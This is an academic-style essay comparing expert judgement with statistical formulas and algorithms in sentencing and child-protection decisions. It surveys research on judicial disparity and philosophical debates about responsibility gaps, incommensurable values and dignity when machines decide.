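Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. A formula might give a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The grandmother two streets away may be a similar reason to overrule the formula in the girl's case. But Meehl and his followers worried that experts see such exceptions too often and override the formula in ordinary cases.

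Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reported a stranger result. Teachers at the University of Oregon had rated 111 graduate students in psychology some time after admitting them. The admissions committee's ratings at entry had a correlation of .19 with these later ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. A formula fitted to the students' exam scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their colleges reached .38. Dawes then put the three measures on the same scale, gave them equal weights without any fitting, and got .48. The committee's figure is shaky, because Dawes could use its ratings for only 23 of the students, but he found much the same pattern in other data:

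| What people predicted | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Illinois students' grades (predicted by students there) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| The same kind of grades (predicted by Oregon students) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
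| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Researchers build the "model of the judges" by finding the weights that best reproduce a judge's own predictions, then using those weights in place of the judge. The model did better than the judge in every row. The usual explanation was that it applies the judge's general policy without the judge's inconsistency from one file to the next. But random weights did about as well as the model, as long as each had the correct sign, so the judges' sense of how much each factor mattered added very little.

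Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one of his examples, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did.

In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were on average about 10 percent more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equal, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper. Bishop and Trout argue that experts should sometimes hand cases over to a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old.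 *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, likewise finds that his early conclusion has held up.

### Choosing what to predict

These comparisons all needed an outcome that both sides accepted. At Oregon, Dawes used later faculty ratings because teachers' impressions largely determined which jobs the students got. A department that wanted people whose research would matter in thirty years might choose a different outcome, and a student the faculty disliked could do well on it. Dawes considered an aim like this, which he called "professional self-actualization", and admitted that nobody could measure it. He suggested using a formula anyway, based on sensible factors such as test scores and letters of recommendation. That may be a good idea, but the evidence that formulas are more accurate doesn't support it, because there is no measured outcome to check the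 formula against.

Likewise, in the invented child-protection office, a formula that predicts injuries better than Hughes does may be no better than she is at weighing safety against family life. These studies do not show that Hughes weighs them well either. Her years in the job are not proof that she does, because the counsellors and doctors in the studies had training and experience too.

Dawes thought the best way to use formulas in a public dispute was to separate questions of fact from questions of value. His example was Denver, where in 1974 the police wanted hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that such bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side brought its own ballistics experts. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and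 they named stopping power, a low risk of serious injury, and a low risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The city council adopted the bullet with the highest score, which had more stopping power than the one the police were using and was less likely to injure people.

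This was a success because much of the quarrel had been about facts, but a value conflict remained. According to Dawes, eight bullets were on the frontier, meaning that no other bullet was better in one respect without being worse in another. Choosing among those eight meant trading stopping power against injury, and the equal weights determined that trade-off although nobody had argued for them. The council at least had to vote on the result and could answer for it.

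Dawes also made an ethical argument for formulas. In 1970 he proposed a points system for sharing out fellowship cuts among Oregon's departments, and his committee told him that human judgement could not be reduced to a system. Six months later it adopted one, having realised that it could not defend cuts it had made by intuition. This fits Williams's view that officials cannot expect strangers to trust their intuitions. Dawes added that exceptions harm other people. If a department admits an applicant with a low score because of some special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score who might have had an equally impressive talent, had anyone looked. An officer who leaves one child at home because the child has a kind grandmother should therefore ask whether anyone checked the other children's files for a similar relative.

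### Arendt and Weizenbaum on calculation

In *Lying in Politics* (1971), Hannah Arendt discussed the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of American decisions about Vietnam. The planners were proud of being rational and attached percentages to the risks and returns of each course of action. Arendt complained that they "did not judge; they calculated". She thought that human affairs could always have gone otherwise, so nobody can derive political decisions from laws like those of physics.

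Much of Arendt's criticism is about bad calculation. Nobody had checked the planners' percentages against results, which Meehl would have insisted on doing, and Arendt says the planners ignored what their own intelligence services told them. But better percentages would not have answered all of her criticism, because she argues that the policy's main aim had become protecting America's image. A planner could have calculated perfectly how to do that without asking whether it justified the deaths it would cause.

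Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up Arendt's contrast in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning people's remarks into questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. When the computer scientist John McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene. He held that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers could do them, especially those that require respect, understanding or love between people.

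Elsewhere in the book, Weizenbaum made a weaker claim, that people should not give computers tasks requiring wisdom as long as they have no way to make computers wise. The stronger claim would hold even if someone found a way, but it needs an account of what the person affected loses when the machine decides correctly. For a patient in therapy, the answer is fairly clear, since being understood by someone is part of what he came for. It is less clear for a man facing prison, who may want a judge to listen to him but may care more about getting the same sentence as others in his position. Weizenbaum's objection also applies equally to a clerk who reads a sentence off a printed table, since the clerk shows the defendant no more understanding than a machine would.

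### Fifty judges and twenty files

Federal judges in the United States had very wide discretion in sentencing when Weizenbaum was writing. For most crimes they could choose anything from probation to a long maximum term, they seldom had to give reasons, and defendants could rarely appeal the length of a lawful sentence. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, attacked this system in *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973). He called the judges' powers "terrifying and intolerable for a society that professes devotion to the rule of law". He described a colleague who had decided on a four-year sentence and made it five after the defendant abused him in court.

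Frankel blamed the lack of law more than the judges' characters. Legislatures had not told judges what sentences were for. A sentence can give an offender what he deserves, deter other people, protect the public from him, or show him mercy, and these aims often conflict. A frightened nineteen-year-old who carried drugs across a border once may deserve little punishment and pose no danger, but a judge who wants to deter other couriers has a reason to be severe. English law still lists five purposes and lets the judge decide their relative importance, as Elizabeth Tiarks, who studies sentencing, explained to the mathematics magazine Plus. In her example, an offender seriously injured someone with a hammer, and a Crown Court gave him a three-year community sentence. A judge who put punishment first would probably have sent him to prison.

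For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent the same twenty files, drawn from real cases, to fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont and asked what sentence they would impose in each. In one extortion case, the answers ranged from three years in prison with no fine to twenty years with a $65,000 fine. In sixteen of the twenty cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison at all.

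The judges worked from paper files and knew that nobody would serve the sentences. They might have been more careful, or agreed more, with a defendant in front of them. But they all had the same files, so the usual excuse that no two cases are the same doesn't apply. The study is the best early evidence for premise 6 of the argument from equal treatment, that people in the same circumstances can get different decisions depending on who takes the file. It doesn't show why the judges differed. Some may have put deterrence first and others mercy, or they may have had the same aims but estimated the risk of another crime differently.

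### One robbery in the grid

Frankel proposed a commission that would draw up a detailed chart of sentencing factors, with numbers where possible, and suggested that computers might one day help. Congress created such a commission in 1984, and its guidelines took effect in November 1987. They reduced each case to two numbers, an offence level from 1 to 43 for the seriousness of the crime and a criminal history category from I to VI for the offender's record. A table gives a range of months for each of the 258 combinations.

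Suppose a man called Cole points a pistol at a bank teller and leaves with $8,000. He was convicted once before, for a burglary five years ago that put him in prison for two years, and he pleads guilty early. Under the guidelines of the early 2000s, the judge would have calculated his sentence as follows.

1. Robbery starts at level 20.
2. The money belonged to a bank, which adds 2 levels.
3. He showed a gun, which adds 5.
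4. He admitted his guilt in good time, which takes off 3. His offence level is therefore 20 + 2 + 5 − 3 = 24.
5. His earlier prison sentence counts for 3 points, which puts him in category II.
6. For level 24 and category II, the table gives 57 to 71 months.

The judge could choose any sentence within those fourteen months. Suppose Cole is raising a six-year-old daughter alone. The commission had declared family ties "not ordinarily relevant" to whether a judge could leave the range. The judge could go below 57 months only if something about the case was unusual enough that the commission had not adequately considered it, and the prosecutor could appeal. So the judge might shorten Cole's sentence by a few months because of his daughter, but rarely by years.

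The commission discussed whether to put desert or crime control first, but declined to decide how much each aim of punishment should count. Instead, it used reports on about 10,000 past cases to estimate what sentences judges had been giving, then adjusted the results, often upwards, for some crimes. Much like Dawes's models of people predicting grades, this method drew a policy from many people's decisions and removed the variation between them. Dawes could check that his models predicted grades better than the people they copied. The commission had nothing similar to check against, so its table could make sentences more alike without anyone knowing whether it made them more just.

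### Whether judges became more alike

James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith measured the guidelines' effect on differences between judges in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999). Many federal courts assign cases at random, so over hundreds of cases, two judges in the same courthouse should get roughly the same mix of crimes and defendants. Any lasting difference between their average sentences must therefore come from the judges. In 1986 and 1987, just before the guidelines, the expected difference between two typical judges was about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. Between 1988 and 1993 it was about 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The guidelines thus seem to have brought judges' sentences closer together, though less than one might expect from a table that Congress had made binding.

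However, these averages may understate how much the judges disagreed. Suppose one judge gives every robber six years and every fraudster two, and another does the reverse. If each hears equal numbers of both, both judges average four years, and this method would find no difference between them, although every defendant's sentence depends on which judge he gets. On the other hand, the comparison used the sentences that judges announced. Before 1987, a parole commission with its own guidelines decided when most long-term prisoners were released, so two prisoners with different sentences for the same crime might have served about the same time. Judging by time in prison, the earlier system was probably more even than it looked.

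In January 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising the permitted range based on facts that no jury had found. The court kept the guidelines but made them advisory. Crystal Yang studied the consequences in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), using records of nearly 400,000 defendants. While the guidelines were binding, a relatively harsh judge gave a defendant about 2.8 months more than an average judge would have. After the guidelines became advisory, this difference roughly doubled.

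The public data did not name the judges, so Yang had to match cases to judges using other records, and her results depend on that matching. It is also hard to say how much of the increase was bad. The guidelines had treated one gram of crack cocaine like a hundred grams of powder, a ratio that mainly affected black defendants and that the commission itself came to oppose. In 2007 the Supreme Court allowed judges to reject the ratio. If only some judges then did so, the differences between judges grew because some had stopped applying a bad rule. Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, made the general point in remarks that appear in Simple Justice's *Disparity or Proportionality* (2015). She said that nobody can talk about disparity without saying what purposes and characteristics make two defendants similar. For example, two equally guilty robbers are alike if the purpose of sentencing is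 deserved punishment, but they may not be if the purpose is to protect the public and one of them is sixty and ill.

These studies all look at judges, but the table also gave more power to prosecutors, who choose the charges. Cole's prosecutor could add a charge of showing a gun during a violent crime, which by law carries at least seven years on top of any other sentence. To avoid counting the gun twice, the judge would leave out the 5 levels for it, so Cole's offence level would fall to 19 and his range for the robbery to 33 to 41 months. With the extra 84 months, the total would be 117 to 125 months. The prosecutor's decision would add about five years to the sentence, whereas the judge controls fourteen months at most. Prosecutors do not have to explain such decisions in public, and they often use them to bargain for a guilty plea.

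In *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (2014), Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr followed cases from arrest instead of starting with the charge or the offence level. Black defendants got sentences almost 10 percent longer than comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes, and prosecutors' first charging decisions explained most of the gap. A study that compares only defendants with the same offence level would miss the effect of those decisions, because they help determine the level. Officials can therefore have wide discretion over a rule's inputs even when the rule is applied uniformly.

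### What the table took from the judge

In *Fear of Judging* (1998), Kate Stith and José Cabranes, a federal judge, thought that sentencing had traditionally been a moral judgement by one person on another. The judge faced the defendant, considered what he had done and who he was, and took responsibility for punishing him in the community's name. Under the guidelines, the judge still announced the sentence, but much of the hearing had become an argument about points. She might have to pronounce a sentence she thought unjust and say that the table required it, much as Captain Vere in *Billy Budd* tells his officers about martial law. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, similarly treats sentencing as an excellent example of officials deciding by moral judgement, which requires an individual assessment of the offender, the offence and the public interest.

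The objection shows what a conscientious judge loses, but the defendant's loss is harder to identify. In the 1974 extortion case, any of the fifty judges would have given him a personal moral judgement, but his sentence could have been three years or twenty. Stith and Cabranes favoured flexible guidance, with judges giving reasons that higher courts could review, rather than a return to unexplained sentences. This addresses Frankel's complaint about lawlessness better than the complaint about unequal treatment.

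Aristotle had explained in book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that some flexibility is necessary because laws have to be general, and on some matters no general statement is always correct. When a case arises that the lawgiver did not foresee, the judge should correct the law by saying what the lawgiver would have said if he had been there. Aristotle called this equity and compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. In the *Rhetoric* he gives the example of a law against wounding people with an iron instrument. A man who hits someone while wearing an iron ring breaks the letter of that law, but a fair judge would not convict him.

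Earlier in the *Rhetoric*, though, Aristotle says that good laws should settle as much as possible and leave as little as possible to judges, because lawmakers deliberate at length about future cases while judges have to decide quickly about people they may like or hate. Frankel could have quoted that passage when criticizing the judge who added a year. Equity helps less with value conflicts than with oversights. The judge in the ring case can tell what the lawmakers wanted, since they were plainly thinking about weapons. The judge sentencing Cole cannot decide how much Cole's daughter should count by asking what the commission would have said about the aims of punishment, because the commission had considered those aims and refused to rank them.

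Australian courts took the opposite approach to American courts. In 1975 two judges of the Supreme Court of Victoria wrote that every sentence is the judge's "instinctive synthesis" of everything relevant to punishment. The judge identifies the relevant factors, discusses their importance, and then reaches a single sentence without adding or subtracting a number of months for each. Australia's highest court, the High Court, endorsed this method in *Markarian v The Queen* in 2005, a few months after *Booker*. It had already rejected a scheme that based sentences for drug couriers mainly on the weight of the drugs, partly because such arithmetic does not account for how much the considerations in sentencing conflict.

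Robert Veen's case illustrates the High Court's point. Veen killed a man in 1975, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter rather than murder because he had brain damage. He killed again within a year of his release, and a judge sentenced him to life imprisonment. His brain damage was a reason for a shorter sentence, because it made him less to blame, but also for a longer one, because it made him more dangerous. In 1988 the High Court upheld the life sentence by four votes to three. The majority said that the purposes of punishment are guideposts that sometimes point in different directions. A points system would have to score brain damage, and it is hard to say whether the score should be positive or negative. Modern risk scores raise the same difficulty. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026) lists parental neglect and experience of domestic violence among the factors that can increase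 an offender's score, though many people would think that these make him less to blame.

Under instinctive synthesis, judges acknowledge the conflict but reveal little about how they resolved it. Australian judges give reasons, often long ones, and higher courts can overturn a sentence that is plainly excessive or inadequate. But a judge who lists eleven considerations and then imposes six years has not explained why the sentence is six years rather than five. Someone in Cole's position could learn everything the judge had considered and still not know how much his daughter had affected the sentence.

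### Incommensurable aims and the sentencing machine

David Hodgson, a judge of appeal in New South Wales who also wrote philosophy, had a theory of what happens in that last step, which McCay (2018) describes in *The Value of Consciousness and Free Will in a Technological Dystopia*. Hodgson distinguished algorithmic reasoning, in which the premises and rules guarantee the conclusion, from what he called plausible reasoning, in which the reasons are inconclusive and the person has to judge. In McCay's example, someone must choose between keeping a promise to help a friend and going to dinner with a person he finds attractive. Duty and desire are different kinds of reason, so no rule can add them up. Hodgson thought that people could still decide such things rationally because they are conscious, and that computers without consciousness could not.

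If this is right, it applies to sentencing. Desert concerns what Veen did and protection concerns what he might do, and they have no obvious common unit. A program can output a number of years, but on Hodgson's view it would be applying a trade-off somebody built into it, whereas a judge could respond to the reasons themselves. But this argument depends heavily on Hodgson's theory, which requires a kind of free will that many philosophers reject. McCay says he assumes the theory, or something like it, without defending it. Like Nagel, Hodgson leaves it unclear how to tell good judgement from prejudice.

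McCay has since relied less on consciousness. In a summary of his 2025 article *Apples and oranges*, he says that incommensurability may slow the automation of legal work but won't stop it entirely, and he proposes a kind of Turing test for whether a system handles conflicts between incommensurable values well. He repeated the idea in *An incommensurability benchmark* (2026) and asked readers how to build it. Such a test is difficult to build because it needs an answer key, and people disagree about the answer in an open value conflict. Meehl's successors met the same difficulty when they had no agreed outcome.

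Defenders of automated sentencing have several replies. In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, Thomsen (2020) argues that only some of a case's endless features matter to a just sentence, and that a theory of punishment has to specify which ones and how. If a theory can do this for a judge, programmers can write it into an algorithm, which will combine the factors more reliably than a person. Thomsen would still let a judge decide, for example, whether mitigating circumstances exist, and use the algorithm to calculate how much they reduce the sentence. Dawes recommended the same division of labour, in which people identify the relevant factors and machines add them up.

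It assumes that someone has already chosen the theory. Thomsen accepts that theories of punishment conflict and proposes choosing the sentence with the highest expected moral choiceworthiness. To calculate this, a judge scores each sentence under each theory, multiplies each score by their confidence in that theory, and adds up the results. Suppose a judge is 60 percent confident in a theory based on desert and 40 percent confident in one based on protection. A two-year sentence scores 10 under the desert theory and 0 under the protection theory, while a five-year sentence scores 4 and 8.

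- Two years: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0
- Five years: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6

So the judge should choose two years. But this result assumes that a point of desert equals a point of protection. If each point of protection is worth one and a half points of desert, the five-year sentence scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2 and becomes the better choice. Neither theory provides this ratio, so someone has to stipulate it. Thomsen's method can handle uncertainty about which theory is true, but it brings back the problem McCay complains about, the lack of a common unit.

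Another paper, *Predicting Proportionality*, avoids the theories. It proposes an algorithm that predicts what a judge in the same jurisdiction would regard as a proportionate sentence, meaning one that fits the seriousness of the crime. Judges may weigh the factors however they like, and nobody has to state a formula or agree on what punishment is for. The algorithm is another model of the judges, and it should improve on them if their main fault is inconsistency. Thomsen objects that past sentences make poor training data, because there is good reason to think that courts punish too harshly. An algorithm that learned from them would repeat that injustice more consistently. If judges disagree about the purpose of punishment, the average of their sentences may also be one that none of them could defend. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen make a similar objection to using language models to find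 the ordinary meaning of a law. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), they say that this replaces the judge's ruling on what the law is with a prediction of many people's subjective judgements.

The defenders' simplest argument is that judges have no common unit either. Vincent Chiao would compare the machine with existing courts rather than with an ideal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar accept that small improvements are worth having, but reply that nobody can call a change an improvement without knowing what it is supposed to approach. Ryberg, in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, examines the hope that machine learning could reduce differences between judges, and Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, asks how to tell whether one sentencing algorithm performs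 better than another. Agreement between courts is easy to measure, but it is only one aim of sentencing.

Mirko Bagaric, an Australian law professor and long-standing critic of instinctive synthesis, has the best answer to McCay. He first argues that the evidence does not show that longer sentences deter more crime. If he is right, judges can stop lengthening sentences for deterrence, and the frightened drug courier's case becomes much easier. For the conflicts that remain, Bagaric and Gabrielle Wolf argued in *Sentencing by Computer* (2018) that a program could apply settled weights to the known aggravating and mitigating factors more openly and predictably than judges do. A judge who gives Veen life has also weighed blame against danger, whether or not she can state the weights she used. If the weights are written down, Veen's lawyers and everyone else can challenge them.

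A judge can reply that she has no fixed rate for trading danger against reduced blame. She decided that danger outweighed reduced blame in Veen's case, and she need not decide the same way for an offender with a milder injury or a shorter record. In David Wiggins's terms, this would be a "common or garden" conflict, with no general rate of exchange. But if the next defendant with brain damage gets a different result, he may fairly ask why, and the judge then has to point to a difference between the cases. If she can do so every time, her reasons begin to look like a rule that Bagaric could program, but if she can't, the defendant has grounds to suspect that there was no difference.

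Bagaric's openness creates a risk that the judges' secrecy does not, because a legislature that can see the weights can change them for every defendant at once, and may do so after a single notorious crime. Congress did something like this with crack cocaine in 1986. Thomsen considers automated sentencing desirable in theory, but because of this danger concludes that countries where politicians compete to be harsh on criminals should perhaps not attempt it.

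## From 2004: who answers when a machine decides

When people write the weights a program applies, anyone who dislikes a result can ask them for their reasons. This is harder when the program has learned its weights from data. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be able to answer for what a learning machine does. When an ordinary machine injures someone, we usually hold its designer or operator responsible, because they controlled how it would behave. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither of them chose or could foresee. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept that they will do harm for which nobody is responsible.

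Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who are plainly trying to surrender. The programmers did not intend the attack, the commander did not order it, and it makes no sense to punish the aircraft. Sparrow thought a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

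Matthias and Sparrow worried mainly about accidents and errors, but in a value conflict someone can lose even if everything works as intended. Matthias's argument does not apply to the director of the invented child-protection office, because she controlled where the line was set and knew that setting it at 15 would take some children away from loving mothers.

It might apply if she replaced the line with a model that had learned from ten years of officers' decisions. Then nobody would have decided how much a loving mother should count. Engineers could estimate how much she counts in the model by testing it on pairs of invented files that differ only in the details about the mother. But until someone does this and approves the result, the office would be weighing safety against family life in proportions that nobody has accepted.

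### Finding someone to answer

The most common reply to Matthias is that we can trace responsibility back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may have no control over his car when he crashes, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, we could hold the director responsible for choosing the model. The comparison is imperfect because the driver did something wrong before the crash, whereas the director may have chosen a well-tested model for good reasons.

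In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that there is a gap. As Danaher describes Tigard's view in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), either we can trace responsibility to people, who then answer for the machine, or we can't, in which case nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. This seems right about blame. But the girl's parents can want to know why they lost her without wanting to blame anyone, and Tigard's argument does not show that they are mistaken to ask.

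In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener argues that AI produces too much responsibility. He starts from Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. All drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, so this driver is answerable for the death. On the usual view he is not, because people answer only for what reflects their judgement. Kiener thinks the driver would disrespect the child's parents if he told them that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, though a sentence or two may be enough.

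To support this, Kiener cites the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason someone fails to act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. If a father should have taken his children to the beach today but didn't, he should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

Kiener then considers a self-driving car. Carol wrote its software, which sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear weather and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused this. On Kiener's account, Carol and Dan are both answerable for the crash, and the testers, regulators and executives may be too. This creates a dilemma, because nobody could realistically question them all, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for someone to volunteer.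 If Carol takes responsibility, others can hold her answerable without treating her unfairly.

The girl's parents would also have plenty of people to ask. The director, the data staff and the officer who collects the girl all help cause the separation, and the office is obliged to guard against breaking up families. The lorry driver can truthfully say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. The director cannot give that answer, because she adopted her rule knowing that it would separate some families. She has to explain why she accepted that harm. So it is easier to find someone to answer for a tragic choice than for an accident, but harder for that person to give a good answer.

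### Acting for the right reasons

Some philosophers think a machine's decision lacks something even if people can answer for it. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that a machine that always did the right thing would still not do it for the right reasons. They imagined a racist who joins the army because he longs to kill members of an ethnic group that makes up most of an invading army. He obeys the laws of war and kills only lawful targets. Even so, it seems better to send someone else. An autonomous weapon would neither hate its victims nor care about them, so they compared it to a soldier who kills lawfully and feels nothing. They concluded that its inability to act for the right reasons counts against using such a weapon, though other considerations, such as saving civilians, might outweigh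 this.

Hughes and Price would decide differently about the girl, each for a good reason, while the computer only checks whether 16 is at least 15.

A defender of the rule can trace the reasons, like the responsibility, back to the people who set it. A smoke alarm cannot care about the people asleep upstairs, but whoever installed it did, and the director chose 15 because she cared about children's safety. This reply is good but incomplete, because her only reason to remove this particular girl was the score. Kiener's account does not help either, since Carol, Dan and a dozen others could each explain their contribution without any of them having had a reason for the particular outcome.

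The argument can also count against human deciders. Hughes might remove the girl because she fears what the newspapers will say if the girl dies. Marvin Frankel's colleague acted for a bad reason when he added a year to a sentence after the defendant abused him, and a binding table would have made that harder. If it matters that deciders act for the right reasons, a procedure with no motives may be better than an official with bad ones, and parents can seldom tell what an official's motives are.

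### Whose dilemma it is

Sparrow (2021) gives a different explanation of what is missing in *Why machines cannot be moral*. He asks us to imagine Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do all they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam is torn, so he consults a phone app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists with astounding accuracy. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

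Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who follows an engineer's advice about his car. Brian and Charles act sensibly, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves it wasn't their fault. Adam, however, seems shallow. If he later feels remorse, it will be about what he decided, and having used the best app available won't comfort him.

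Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains that this is because a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that a sum does not. Anyone good at arithmetic could do Brian's calculation for him. Other people can advise Adam but cannot make the decision for him, and the value of their advice depends partly on how they have lived. A friend who once had to make the same decision about her own father may help him more than a stranger who says the same thing. Sparrow thinks a machine cannot feel remorse and has no life that could show whether it understood its own advice, so we cannot call it wise or foolish.

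This is close to what Peter Winch thought about Captain Vere, except that Sparrow denies that two people in Adam's position could decide differently and be equally right.

Much of the example's force comes from the fact that Adam is Zack's son. If Hughes falls ill, the office will give the girl's file to Price, and nobody will think it has taken away a decision only Hughes could make. Adam could not hand his decision to a neighbour in the same way. The decision about the girl seems to belong to the office, which could assign it to an officer or let the director make it in advance for every family.

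Sparrow himself says that because machines cannot be ethical, human beings do all the ethics involved in using them. He holds designers or users responsible for whatever a machine does in situations they did not anticipate. This seems hard to reconcile with *Killer Robots*, where he thought it would be unfair to hold them responsible. He adds that when the stakes are high enough, the prospect of such responsibility may be a strong reason not to use AI. His argument therefore gives the director a reason for caution but does not rule out her scoring rule. If she adopts it, she still faces the dilemma herself and can't tell the parents that the computer decided.

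### Someone who bears the weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Christine Susienka argues that letting AI make grave decisions about people can degrade their dignity, even if it always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Her main examples are judges and doctors, whose roles give them duties to particular defendants and patients.

Susienka relies on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are entitled to simply as human moral agents. A judge shows a defendant this respect by endorsing the sentence as her own, aware of what it will do to his life, and by telling him herself. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. A judge who only reports a program's output does not bear that weight. Susienka holds that the program cannot bear it either, because it lacks self-consciousness, emotions and human vulnerability.

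The replies to Matthias weaken this argument less than they weaken the other two. Tigard's argument does not affect it because Susienka is not looking for someone to blame for a mistake. Pointing out that many people are answerable does not help either, because she thinks that recognition also fails when the weight is spread so thinly that nobody acknowledges carrying it. Ten people could each explain their part in the scoring system to the girl's mother without any of them ever having considered what losing her daughter would mean to her.

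The office could ask an officer to check each score and sign the decision. Susienka doubts this would be enough, because officials feel pressure to agree with the machine. She cites a 2019 report for the Council of Europe by Karen Yeung, who warned that people in this role may become "moral crumple zones", there mainly to absorb the blame for systems they only partly control.

Susienka goes too far when she writes that probability tells us nothing about any individual case, and that she deserves a judgement about her own case instead of a report about people like her. A doctor who tells a patient that nine in ten people with her condition recover has told her something useful about herself. Experts who meet a person also compare him with others they have known, and interviews did not help the Minnesota counsellors beat the clerk's equation. Statistics do leave out whatever nobody recorded,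 such as the grandmother two streets away, and that supports Susienka's point better than a general distrust of probability.

She also considers the argument from equal treatment. If every defendant went before the same unbiased program, she says, it would treat them all the same, but nobody would have recognised them as people of equal worth in a vulnerable position. This is plausible, but people who are recognised in this way still have a claim to equal treatment. A mother may feel that a careful, kind officer took her seriously and still think it unfair that another officer would have left her daughter at home.

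Susienka allows that people who have suffered from biased officials might prefer a machine, and she would not stop them from having one. But if families could choose, the office's decisions would be less uniform than the rule was supposed to make them. Two families in the same circumstances could get different decisions because one had asked for a person. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, for instance when the alternative is a long delay, but thinks people should then admit what they are giving up.

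She also worries about the people who stop deciding. She quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who thinks that in a free society every statement about what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to impose a harsh law on the man in front of her is likely to ask that question, but people who let a machine apply the law may stop asking it. Williams had a similar reason for wanting politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things. The director could reduce the danger by reading some of the files herself each month and meeting some of the parents.

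### Danaher's case for leaving some gaps open

Danaher agrees that tragic choices are a burden, but thinks this is sometimes a reason to let machines make them. He first argues that such choices are common. He accepts value pluralism and adds that each person is unique, so a doctor who gives the last ventilator to one patient has not discharged her duty to the other. The same is true of less dramatic choices, such as giving money to a charity that treats parasitic worms abroad instead of a local charity for homeless people. Even if the first charity does more good, the homeless people still suffer. Danaher thinks his argument may hold even if all values reduce to one. As long as people are unsure how to rank freedom against well-being, they will keep wondering whether they chose correctly.

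He then describes three ways in which people cope:

- *Illusion.* They persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic. This spares them distress and lets them get on with their work, but they have to ignore the truth, and the illusion may not last.
- *Delegation.* They let someone else decide. Two farmers who quarrel over a common field can ask an arbitrator to divide it. But the burden may fall heavily on the person they choose, and people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.
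- *Taking responsibility.* They make the choice and live with it. This develops their moral character, but others may blame them unfairly for a choice that had no good answer, and they may suffer from guilt.

According to Danaher, delegating a decision to a machine burdens people less than delegating it to another person. If Hughes asks Price to decide, Price may lie awake instead of her, but a machine will not. To get this benefit, Hughes and everyone else must accept a responsibility gap, in which the machine cannot be responsible and people must not trace the responsibility back to her. Danaher thinks that much of the relief comes from people being able to say, before the decision, that it is not their responsibility to make this choice or bear its moral burden.

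Danaher limits his claim to tragic choices where people are confident that the system is reliable and really deals with the competing values. It would not apply to machines that could suffer. He also says people should keep enough decisions for themselves to stay practised at making them.

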